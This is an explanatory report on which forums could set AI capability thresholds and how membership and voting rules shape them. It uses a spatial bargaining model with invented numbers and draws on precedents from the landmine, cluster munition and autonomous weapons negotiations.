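# Who sets AI capability thresholds: the choice of negotiating forum and its effects

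## Capability thresholds and the forums that could set them

A capability threshold is a level of AI capability that triggers a duty, such as testing the system, notifying a government or halting development. Several kinds of body could set one. Companies have written them into their own safety policies, lawmakers have mostly used limits on the computing power used in training instead, and governments have started to discuss international thresholds. The choice of body affects how strict a threshold is, which developers it binds, who can check it and how long it lasts.

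The most prominent international request so far leaves the main points open. On 21 September 2026, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by 22 political leaders. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The leaders asked UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not specify any thresholds or say who should define them. Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that governments would have to negotiate those details. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Seven weeks later, Britain, France, seven other governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They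 promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, but again specified no threshold.

### The parts of a threshold

A usable threshold has four parts: a quantity to measure, a level of that quantity, a duty that begins at that level, and a party that decides when a system has crossed it. The September Call supplies only the duty, which is unusual because it requires states to meet and places no requirement on the developer. A company whose model crossed the threshold would have no additional duty as a result until the states had met and reached an agreement.

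The quantity can be computing power, capability or risk.

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. It serves as a proxy for capability because models trained with more operations tend to be more capable. The usual example is the EU's AI Act, which, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Heim and Koessler write in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that the provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack. They also note that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training when they wrote, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so reaching the EU's threshold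 would take roughly 53,000 such chips running for a week at their full rated speed.

Most examples of capability thresholds come from frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which capability levels trigger which safeguards. A company might decide that once a model can give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, it will not release the model without stronger protections. To apply a threshold like this, the company compares its written description with the results of model evaluations, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In this example, the company both sets the threshold and decides whether its model has reached it. Companies settled on capability thresholds for biological risks because capability tracks risk better than compute does and is easier to measure than risk itself,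 according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body.

A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a US aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI risk threshold might require that a model not raise the probability of a cyberattack of a certain cost by more than a set number of percentage points. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably, so the paper advises companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and to rely on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

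The meaning of "capability threshold" varies, so a negotiator would need to define it. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a capability threshold by a capability together with the safeguards that would be adequate for it, and reserves "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. To apply a red line, the deciding party has to judge only whether the model has the capability, but to apply a capability threshold in this sense it must also judge whether the safeguards are adequate, which leaves far more room for dispute.

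Measurement alone cannot determine where to set the level. At a workshop that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held during the AI Action Summit in Paris, participants described thresholds as answers to "how safe is safe enough?" and warned that precise probabilities can hide value judgements. (The organisers' summary has the same main title as the Koessler paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.) If the participants are right, the fourth part and the choice of level are political matters, and somebody needs the standing to decide them.

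In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts, who rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Letting companies alone set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of 98 statements, and letting governments alone set them scored −0.42. The experts preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). No international body with the power to bind developers includes all of these groups, so choosing a forum means leaving out at least one of them.

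### The kinds of forum

A forum is any body or process in which participants can set a threshold. The table describes the typical form of seven kinds of forum, though some individual bodies differ.

| Forum | Membership | Decision rule | Legal force | Access to the models | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 member states | Majority vote; two-thirds on important questions | Recommendations to states | None of its own | Months for a resolution, years for a new institution |
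| Consensus treaty conference | States that choose to take part, often most of the world | One objection blocks adoption | Binds the states that ratify | None, unless the treaty creates inspections | Years, sometimes decades |
| Club, such as the G7 | A few selected states, sometimes with companies | All members agree | Usually a political promise | Through members that host developers | Months |
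| Bilateral channel | Two states | Both agree | Anything from an informal understanding to a treaty | Through each state's powers over its own companies | Weeks to years |
| Legislature or regulator | Lawmakers or officials of one jurisdiction | Majority vote, or a decision under delegated powers | Binds companies within reach, with penalties | Can compel it | A year or more for a statute, months for a regulator's update |
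| Standards body | National standards organisations and technical experts, many from companies | Broad agreement, then a ballot that needs more than a simple majority | Voluntary until a law or contract adopts the standard | Whatever companies choose to share | Two to four years |
| Company agreement | The companies that sign | Each consents for itself | Mostly voluntary | Full, for each company's own models | Weeks to months |

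A consensus rule gives every state at a treaty conference a veto, because nothing passes if any participant objects. Standards bodies also speak of consensus, but they mean the absence of sustained opposition, and a lone objector can lose. The General Assembly decides by vote. In November 2026 one of its committees approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). At a conference with a consensus rule, either of them could have blocked the text. However, those who lose a majority vote in the Assembly can ignore the result, because a resolution of this kind is only a recommendation.

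A club is a forum of a few selected members that agree rules among themselves and may press others to follow. Fewer parties can object than at a large conference, but the rules can go only as far as the members will accept. For example, the developers who signed the Paris Declaration agreed to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. Evaluators' access therefore depends on the developers' consent, whereas a legislature could have required it.

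AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights organisation, criticised the September Call mainly as too slow. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on undisturbed, and that the EU and the US government could hold the leading developers to account now by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against computer attacks (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He is probably right about speed. But laws against computer attacks punish attacks after they happen and apply regardless of a system's capability, so they would not replace a threshold meant to trigger action beforehand.

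These forums form what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that deal with one subject, with none ranked above the others. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) applied the term to AI in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They cited a Council of Europe inventory of 166 AI governance initiatives from international organisations and 154 from national authorities between 2015 and 2021, and they found no central regulator. Trade, by contrast, has the World Trade Organization at its centre.

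When no forum outranks the others, countries and companies can choose where to negotiate. Forum shopping means choosing the existing forum most likely to produce the result one wants. Forum shifting means moving an issue from the forum that handles it to another one, existing or new. How credibly a country or company can threaten to do either depends on its outside option, which is what it can get if it leaves the talks or they fail. A country that hosts several leading developers has a good outside option because its companies can keep working without an agreement. Within a single country, forums are ranked, and the dispute is over pre-emption, in which national law displaces state or local law on the same subject. A company that faces a strict threshold in one state may find it easier to seek a looser national law than to persuade that state's lawmakers.

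### Four outcomes

Forums can be compared by what happens to the thresholds they produce, and four outcomes cover most of what is in dispute.

A threshold's strictness depends on how early the duty begins and how much it demands. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a compute threshold below the level of current frontier models is the most cautious but may burden developers unnecessarily, while one above that level applies only to future models, whose abilities are hard to predict. A low threshold with a mild duty, such as submitting a form, can still be less strict than a high threshold that requires a halt.

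A rule's coverage is the share of frontier AI development done by those it binds. The number of signatories is a poor guide to coverage. A treaty with 150 parties that host no frontier developers would cover almost none of this development, while an agreement between two states that host most of the developers could cover most of it.

Checking is the ability of someone other than the developer to establish that a system has crossed the threshold. Among the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed, the statement "thresholds should be verifiable by external actors" had the highest score, 1.56. The experts trusted accredited third parties to verify thresholds (1.28) more than state actors (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79).

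Durability is how long a threshold keeps its effect. That effect can end abruptly, as when the US government rescinded an executive order that had set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or fade while the text stays in force.

No forum does well on all four outcomes, because the features that help with one often damage another. For example, adding a reluctant state to the talks raises potential coverage, but if the forum works by consensus, that state can hold out for a higher threshold or a lighter duty. Leaving it out lets the others agree on a stricter rule, but the rule does not bind that state's developers. Low coverage may also shorten the life of the rule. Tallberg and colleagues warn that states with less regulation could gain a competitive edge, and members who see outsiders pull ahead have a reason to leave.

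Companies are in the best position to measure capability and have the most to lose from the result. In the survey, the statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds ranked second of 98 statements, with a score of 1.54. There is also some direct evidence that a forum's composition would affect what it decides. Private-sector participants leaned slightly against using compute thresholds to select models for further scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79). Both groups agreed that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, but private-sector participants agreed much less strongly (0.50 against 1.33). Only about a fifth of the respondents who gave a sector worked in the private sector, and survey opinions are not votes in a negotiation, so the size of these gaps should not carry much weight,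 though their direction is what one would expect. An agreement among companies could be quick and well informed but omit the duty to notify an outside body.

The legal force that makes a treaty hard to leave also makes it hard to amend, which is a problem when its compute threshold becomes outdated. Heim and Koessler reported that the compute used to train leading models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest training run reaches a limit set ten times above it in around twenty months, and more and more models cross it after that. Better algorithms also produce the same capability with fewer operations, so some capable models stay below the limit. A fixed threshold can therefore become too strict for some models and too loose for others. A regulator with delegated powers can correct it in months. The parties to a treaty usually have to negotiate a new agreement,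 unless the original gave some body the power to adjust the number. A company can raise or lower its own threshold at any time.

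## How membership and voting rules shape the threshold

The same governments, with the same preferences, could agree on different thresholds in different forums, because forums differ in who has to agree. One way to work out how much the thresholds would differ is to use a spatial model, which places every possible threshold on a line and gives each government a favourite point on it.

### The model

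Let s be the strictness of a rule, with 0 standing for no rule. Government i has an ideal strictness sᵢ and dislikes a rule more the further it lies from that ideal, in either direction. A rule stricter than the ideal misses it by s − sᵢ, while having no rule misses it by sᵢ. The government therefore prefers the rule to nothing as long as s − sᵢ is no more than sᵢ, which gives:

s ≤ 2sᵢ

The government's limit is 2sᵢ. A government with an ideal of 3 would accept a rule of 6, because having no rule would be just as bad.

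Under unanimity every government has to accept the threshold, so the ceiling is twice the lowest ideal among them. In this model a new member lowers the ceiling only if its ideal is lower than everyone else's. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory around actors who can block any change, whom he called veto players. Ganghof (2003) reviews this research and describes its basic idea, which is that actors with a veto will use it against policies that harm their interests. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of rules that everyone prefers to the status quo, or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it.

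Under majority voting with free amendments, the threshold that the median voter prefers wins. More than half the voters prefer it to anything laxer, and more than half prefer it to anything stricter, so no amendment can beat it. But the vote decides only the treaty's text, and Barrett (1999) stresses in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that participation in a treaty is voluntary. Each government therefore stays out if the text is stricter than it would accept.

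In a bilateral deal, the ceiling is twice the lower of the two governments' ideals. The floor is the lower ideal itself, because both governments would gain by tightening any rule below it. The same floor applies under unanimity.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Seven governments, A to G, have ideal thresholds of 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9. A and B each hold 45% of frontier compute, the computing power used to develop frontier AI, and the other five share the remaining 10%. In the table, coverage is the share of frontier compute held by the governments that join.

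| Forum | Strictness | Who joins | Coverage | Strictness × coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, unanimity | 1 to 2 | All seven | 100% | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| All seven, majority vote | 5 | C, D, E, F and G | 10% | 0.5 |
| A and B only | 1 to 2 | A and B | 90% | 0.9 to 1.8 |

The majority adopts 5, which is above A's limit of 2 and B's limit of 4. Both stay out, so the strictest of the three rules applies to almost none of the activity. The deal between A and B falls within the same range as the unanimous treaty because A's limit is the upper bound in both.

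A bilateral deal is therefore no stricter here, but its advantage is that objections from other governments cannot affect it. Suppose an eighth government with no compute and an ideal of 0.25 joins the unanimous conference. The ceiling there drops from 2 to 0.5, while the deal between A and B stays the same. Small groups may also finish sooner. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) contrasts two rounds of world trade talks: 19 countries agreed a 26% tariff cut in 8 months in 1947, while 125 parties needed 91 months to agree a 38% cut in the round that began in 1986. The later round also covered many more subjects, so membership explains only part of the delay.

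Weighted voting is a fourth possibility. If votes were weighted by compute, B would cast the median vote and the result would be 2, which is A's limit, so all seven would join. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, expect such arrangements wherever some members matter much more than others to an institution's success. Their examples are the vetoes of the UN Security Council's permanent members and the weighted votes of the International Monetary Fund. The more important members demand extra control, and the others grant it to keep them in. For AI, members would have to acknowledge formally that the countries with the most AI development to restrain have the most say over the limits.

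The index in the table's last column multiplies strictness by coverage, which treats a strictness of 4 as worth exactly twice a strictness of 2. Nothing in the model justifies that. If the harm avoided rose with the cube of strictness, the majority's rule would score 12.5 against at most 8 for the unanimous one, and the ranking would reverse. The index also treats every share of compute as equally dangerous. A rule of 5 with 99% coverage scores 4.95, yet a single developer in the missing 1% might be enough to cause a disaster. The index is useful for harms that grow with the total amount of unrestrained development, but it is a poor guide to harms that one developer could cause alone.

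### Depth against breadth

Political scientists call the strictness of an agreement its depth and the size of its membership its breadth. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom observed that many international organisations start with far fewer members than their designers eventually want, and argued that this can be rational. The states that want the most cooperation set a deep standard among themselves and admit others later, instead of weakening the standard at the start to suit everyone.

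In the example, D, E, F and G could form such a club and agree unanimously on anything up to 10, but they hold less than a tenth of the compute. Starting with the keenest participants works well when they also do much of the activity that needs restraining. For frontier AI, the keenest participants and those doing most of that activity may barely overlap.

Gilligan (2004) disputes the trade-off between broad membership and strong obligations, which he shows depends on assuming that all members must set their policy at the same level. Without that assumption, admitting a reluctant state need not weaken anyone else's obligations. He also doubts the historical account of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the World Trade Organization. Much of the GATT's growth came from former colonies that were admitted on easy terms, and India, one of the world's most protectionist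 states, was a member from 1948.

His point changes the example considerably, because if A accepted a threshold of 2 and B one of 4, those two alone would score 2.7 on the index, more than the whole unanimous treaty. But B may refuse to restrain its developers twice as much as its main rival does, and developers could train their models wherever the limit was looser. Tariffs can vary between countries without defeating the purpose of a trade agreement, but capability thresholds probably can't vary as much. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases gave each industrialised country its own limit, from a cut of 8% for several countries to a rise of 10% for Iceland. The United States stayed out anyway, partly because it feared that industry would move to countries without limits, according to Barrett's later article, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). Canada joined, but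 in 2005 its emissions were 30% above its target.

Cihon and colleagues accept the trade-off and expect that a central AI body would have to either restrict its membership to have strong rules or weaken its rules to have a wide membership. They cite the Paris Agreement of 2015 as a warning. Negotiators removed most of its legal obligations so that the US president could approve it without the Senate, and the United States then left. In the model's terms, they had lowered the rule to A's limit and still lost A's share of the coverage. Cihon and colleagues see more promise in splitting a subject into separate treaties, so that powerful states can ratify at least some of them. A government that rejects any duty to halt development might still accept a duty to report incidents.

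Full membership can also make an ineffective treaty look successful. Nearly every state joined the UN's framework convention on climate change, and compliance with it is perfect, but Barrett points out that it does not require anyone to cut emissions. He argues that when everyone has to agree, parties free ride by all doing too little. But a broad, shallow treaty can still leave countries better off than a narrow, deep one if the total cost of a policy falls as more countries share it, as with emissions cuts.

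### Free riding and minimum participation

The model has so far flattered the majority forum. Comparing a rule with no rule makes sense for a government with a veto, whose refusal stops everything. After a majority has adopted a treaty, though, a government that stays out still benefits from the others' restraint. If that free ride is worth b, staying out costs it only sᵢ − b, and its limit falls to:

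s ≤ 2sᵢ − b

With b above 3, even C would refuse a rule of 5. Only D, E, F and G would be left.

A minimum-participation clause lets a treaty take effect only after enough states have ratified it. It is meant to remove the incentive to free-ride, since a state whose membership is needed to reach the minimum cannot stay out and still benefit from the treaty. Almost all international environmental treaties have such a clause, according to McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2015). They modelled a game in which players first vote on the minimum and then decide whether to join, and predicted that the players would choose the efficient size and reach it. In some of their laboratory experiments, the clause worked very well.

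An entry-into-force clause cannot raise a limit above 2sᵢ. Suppose the seven governments adopt a rule of 5 that takes effect once holders of 95% of frontier compute have joined. A and B now know that refusing means no rule at all, but they still prefer that to 5, so the treaty never starts. The clause also gives each of them back the veto that the majority vote had taken away. Something similar happened with the Kyoto Protocol, which needed ratification by a substantial number of countries to enter into force. Barrett judges that this condition did little to change behaviour. When the United States announced that it would not ratify, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by land and forests before they would join. Granting that credit brought them into the treaty but removed much of its effect.

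### The cost of staying out

Members can do better by making it expensive to stay outside, for example by denying outsiders access to their markets. If that costs an outsider c, and the free ride is small enough to ignore, the condition becomes:

s ≤ 2sᵢ + c

At c = 3, A's limit rises from 2 to 5 and B's from 4 to 7. All seven governments accept the majority's rule of 5, so coverage is complete and the index rises from 0.5 to 5. The result is fragile because A's limit is exactly 5, and A would leave if c fell to 2.9.

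The cost to outsiders may grow as members join, in which case the order of joining matters. If each member's market is worth 0.5 to an outsider, the five willing governments impose a cost of 2.5. That is enough to bring in B, who needs 1, but not A, who needs 3. Once B joins, the cost reaches 3 and A joins too. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* (2023) credits this kind of feedback for the success of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances and of the MARPOL convention, whose specifications now apply to over 99% of the oil shipped by sea. A later amendment to the Montreal Protocol includes a trade measure meant to start the feedback once participation passes a critical level.

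*Earth stewardship* describes a gentler version that the economist William Nordhaus proposed for climate policy, in which members give each other trade benefits that outsiders do not get. In both versions, c measures the difference between being a member and being an outsider.

Members may not impose the sanctions they threaten. Barrett argues that sanctions often hurt those who apply them, and that harsher sanctions are less credible. In the favourable case of Montreal, members threatened to ban trade with outsiders in ozone-depleting substances and products containing them. They had their own reason to carry out the threat, because production would otherwise have moved abroad and undone their cuts, but they never had to impose the ban. Kyoto's penalty was much weaker. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could demand a looser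 cap for that period before agreeing to it.

An AI club would be somewhere between these cases. Its members would have a reason to keep out products from uncovered developers, who would otherwise take business from the members' own developers. The value of c would depend on the size of the members' markets rather than their share of compute, so governments with few developers could still impose a significant cost, as the EU might. But if the members' hospitals and businesses already relied on models from A and B, then A and B would know that a ban would immediately hurt the members.

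The same penalty would also have to deter members from withdrawing, since a state can escape its obligations that way. Barrett reasons that a member's most tempting breach is to behave exactly as it would outside the treaty. A credible penalty large enough to prevent that will also prevent smaller violations, if someone can detect them.

### Side payments and linked issues

Governments that want a stricter rule could also pay the reluctant ones to accept it. A needs compensation worth 3 to accept a rule of 5 instead of no rule, and B needs 1. The other five together gain 23, so they can easily afford the total of 4, assuming one unit means the same to everybody. The payment needed depends on what A and B would get otherwise. If the alternative were an agreed rule of 2 covering all seven, A and B would each want 3 to move to 5, which raises the total to 6. The others would then gain only 13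 from the move, but that is still more than the payment.

Barrett is sceptical that money alone can do this. By July 2007, the Montreal Protocol's rich members had contributed $2.27 billion to a fund for poorer ones. In his view, the fund mainly changed the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere. Each rich country would rather let the others pay, so the payments need enforcement too. In AI, the money would also have to go to the countries that already dominate the industry, which would be awkward.

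Compensation through another issue seems more realistic. Koremenos and colleagues cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. When two governments care most about different issues, each can concede on the one it cares less about. Representing such a trade requires a second line for the other issue. A would then accept, as part of a package, some rules that it rejects on their own.

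Linking issues can also help with enforcement. In 2003 the European Union prepared tariffs on Florida citrus fruit, among other goods, after the United States kept steel tariffs that the WTO had ruled illegal. The United States lifted its tariffs before the EU's took effect. Barrett notes that retaliation is easier in trade, where one country can respond directly to another, than in protecting something that everyone shares. Koremenos and colleagues note that larger packages can also lengthen bargaining, give one party more chances to hold up the agreement, and allow failure on one issue to bring down the rest.

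Koremenos and colleagues expect states to restrict membership where cheating is tempting, and to widen it where they disagree about who should bear the costs, because more members create more possible trades. Capability thresholds seem to involve both problems, since developers gain by cheating and a given level affects leading and trailing countries differently. Koremenos and colleagues note that membership alone cannot solve both, and suggest restricting it to help enforcement while negotiating over a wider set of issues to settle the dispute over costs. That favours a small forum with a broad agenda over a large forum that discusses only thresholds.

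### Uncertainty about one's own interests

A government may not know its ideal, because that depends on how dangerous future models will be and whether its own companies will be leading. Suppose A thinks its ideal is equally likely to be 1 or 3. A permanent rule of 5 would be 4 or 2 away from that ideal, an average of 3. Having no rule would be 1 or 3 away, an average of 2, so A refuses the rule.

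A right to leave makes joining the better choice for A, as long as A learns its ideal quickly. After joining, A will leave if it learns that its ideal is 1 and stay if it is 3, which lowers its average miss to 1.5. The others get wider coverage but a less durable agreement, because there is an even chance that A will leave.

Koremenos and colleagues predict that states will respond to this kind of uncertainty with more flexible agreements and more vetoes. Their example of flexibility is the Antarctic Treaty, which states could change only by unanimous consent for its first thirty years. After that, individual states could press for renegotiation under majority rule. Koremenos and colleagues also acknowledge that uncertainty sometimes makes agreement easier. A government that cannot tell whether it will lead or trail in ten years has less reason to hold out for a rule that favours leaders.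 The present leaders in AI probably feel fairly sure of their position, so this effect may be weak for them, where it would be most useful.

Uncertainty about where the danger begins seems to hinder cooperation. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reports experiments in which groups contributed money to prevent a catastrophe without knowing exactly how much would be enough. In one version, a warning narrowed the range and $132 would have guaranteed safety, but the groups still did not take that precaution. Together with earlier experiments, the results suggest that uncertainty may have to fall to somewhere between 30% and 10% of the threshold's value before people cooperate to avoid catastrophe. Nobody can locate a dangerous level of AI capability that precisely, so appealing to a shared danger line may persuade fewer governments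 than its supporters hope.

### Drafting and bluffing

The majority result of 5 depends on anyone being able to propose an amendment. If one government writes the text and the others can only accept or reject it, the result depends on who writes it. Four of the seven governments prefer anything up to 10 to no rule, so G could draft a rule of 9 and win the vote. A could draft a rule of 1 and also win, because everyone prefers 1 to no rule. Under unanimity the drafter has much less influence, since A would write 1 and any of the others would write 2.

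Controlling the text therefore matters most in a majority forum, although a drafter who uses that control fully can lose members. A rule of 9 would drive out C as well as A and B. If G cares about coverage, a rule of 2 is the better proposal.

Koremenos and colleagues deliberately set aside the bargaining between participants, but they recognise that states may misrepresent what they want. In the unanimous forum, A has good reason to do so. If the others draft the text and believe that A's ideal is 1, they will offer 2. If A convinces them that its ideal is only 0.5, they will offer 1, which is exactly what A wants. A government's public hostility to a strict threshold is therefore weak evidence of its real limit, particularly before talks begin. Koremenos and colleagues regard demanding membership conditions as a partial remedy, since a state that accepts a real burden to join shows that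 it values the agreement. But such conditions cannot help if A is one of the two governments that the agreement most needs.

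## Leaving a forum that requires consensus: landmines, cluster bombs and autonomous weapons

Governments that cannot get a strict rule adopted by consensus can accept a weaker one, keep talking, or negotiate elsewhere. They have tried all three in negotiations on weapons. They first discussed landmines, cluster munitions and autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its specific rules are in protocols, which each party can accept or decline. The parties adopt protocols by consensus, so a government can veto even a protocol it would not have to join.

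Consensus has occasionally produced a ban. In 1995 the parties agreed to outlaw blinding lasers. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) contrasts this ban with the many agreements that have been hard to reach. No army depended on such lasers yet, so states gave up little by banning them.

### Landmines

Many armies depended on anti-personnel mines, and when the CCW's parties revised their rules on mines in May 1996, they regulated the weapon instead of banning it. The amended protocol requires anti-personnel mines to be at least as detectable as 8 grams of iron. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must also destroy themselves. No more than 10% may fail to do so within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Governments could delay meeting these standards for up to nine years.

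Canada wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return and sign one before the end of 1997. The talks that followed, known as the Ottawa process, were for governments that already accepted that goal, and a two-thirds majority could adopt the text. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and did not get them. In December 1997, 122 governments signed a treaty that forbids members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. It took effect in March 1999 and eventually had about 165 members, which have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

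The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas stayed out. The treaty's effect on them is harder to judge. The United States gradually stopped deploying mines and reduced its stockpile, as WGCU notes, but it had already banned exports in 1992 and last used mines on a large scale in 1991, so the treaty does not fully explain the change. American restraint also proved reversible. President Trump loosened the policy in 2020, President Biden tightened it in 2022, and in 2024 Biden sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Russia has laid mines there on an enormous scale since invading in 2022.

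Russia's conduct then led some members to leave the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025, citing the Russian threat, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Finland, whose president published the call for AI controls a few months later, had been a member since 2012. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not provide for suspension and a country at war cannot complete a withdrawal. Norway also borders Russia and stayed in, so the threat did not make leaving inevitable. Still, no country had left in the treaty's first quarter-century, and the first to do so all border Russia, which is heavily armed and had never joined.

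### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller bombs over a wide area. Many of these fail to explode on impact and, like landmines, kill people for years afterwards. In November 2006 the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions, and Norway announced that it would start its own talks. At the first meeting of this Oslo process, in February 2007, 46 governments promised to conclude a ban by the end of 2008. A conference in Dublin adopted the text in May 2008, and 94 governments signed it that December. The convention entered into force in August 2010 and now has about 110 parties.

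The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Korea stayed out of the cluster munitions convention, as they had the landmine treaty. Brazil, another producer, also stayed out. By American estimates, countries outside the convention held 85% to 90% of the world's cluster munitions.

Those countries were still in the CCW, where talks continued. In November 2011 a review conference considered a protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and let governments keep newer ones that had a safeguard, such as a self-destruct mechanism. The United States supported it. About 50 governments, many of which had signed the Oslo convention, declared the text unacceptable, and it failed. They feared that a weaker treaty would legitimize weapons the convention had just outlawed.

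Here the governments that had gone elsewhere for a strict rule came back and blocked a weak one. This complicates the usual account of consensus, in which the countries with the weapons block everyone else. In the voting model, a government that wants strict rules always prefers a weak rule to none, but by 2011 these governments already had a strict rule and thought the weak one would undermine it. The protocol would have covered most of the world's stocks, but it is uncertain how much the governments gave up by blocking it, because the weapons it banned outright were already more than thirty years old and armies would probably have retired many of them anyway.

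The behaviour of countries outside the convention has again been mixed. In 2008 the United States promised that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions with a failure rate of 1% or less. It dropped the deadline in 2017 because it did not have enough weapons that met the standard. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, which suggests that the stigma affected the company more than the Pentagon. In 2023 the United States supplied older cluster shells to Ukraine, where both sides were already using such weapons. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention.

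### Autonomous weapons

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without further human approval. The parties to the CCW discussed these weapons at informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a formal group of governmental experts (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). At the review conference of December 2021, most governments wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing this. The conference instead offered ten days of further discussion in 2022. In 2023 the parties asked the experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (quoted by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, 2025).

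A consensus rule also lets a government obstruct a meeting over procedure without arguing about substance. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers, so the whole annual meeting took place informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 meeting was shortened from three days to one and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group.

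Supporters of a treaty had meanwhile turned to the UN General Assembly because it decides by majority, according to the Arms Control Association. Resolutions there first go through the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, which includes every member state.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | What the text asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on governments' views |
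| Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | The same |
| Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Open consultations in New York |
| Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completion of the CCW experts' text, with a view to negotiations |

The figures come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). In October 2026 the First Committee went further and called for states to negotiate an instrument, with support from 163 states, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

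Support stayed high as the resolutions asked for more, but votes for them are a poor measure of readiness to sign a treaty. According to Human Rights Watch, the 2024 resolution did not start negotiations because a few governments, notably the United States, strongly opposed that. The United States did not vote against the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, which asked for reports and consultations, but it voted against the 2025 one. China abstained in 2025, as it had in committee in 2023. By September 2026, only 76 states, 70 of them parties to the CCW, had said they wanted to move to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

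That month the CCW experts completed their elements by consensus. Human Rights Watch says Russia, the United States and others weakened the text before it was agreed. The final version affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. But it leaves out ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, and any mention of predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. American and Russian delegates also removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

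### The November 2026 review conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled on the first day. Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, which no other state supported, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a treaty, which they wanted to finish within a year. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

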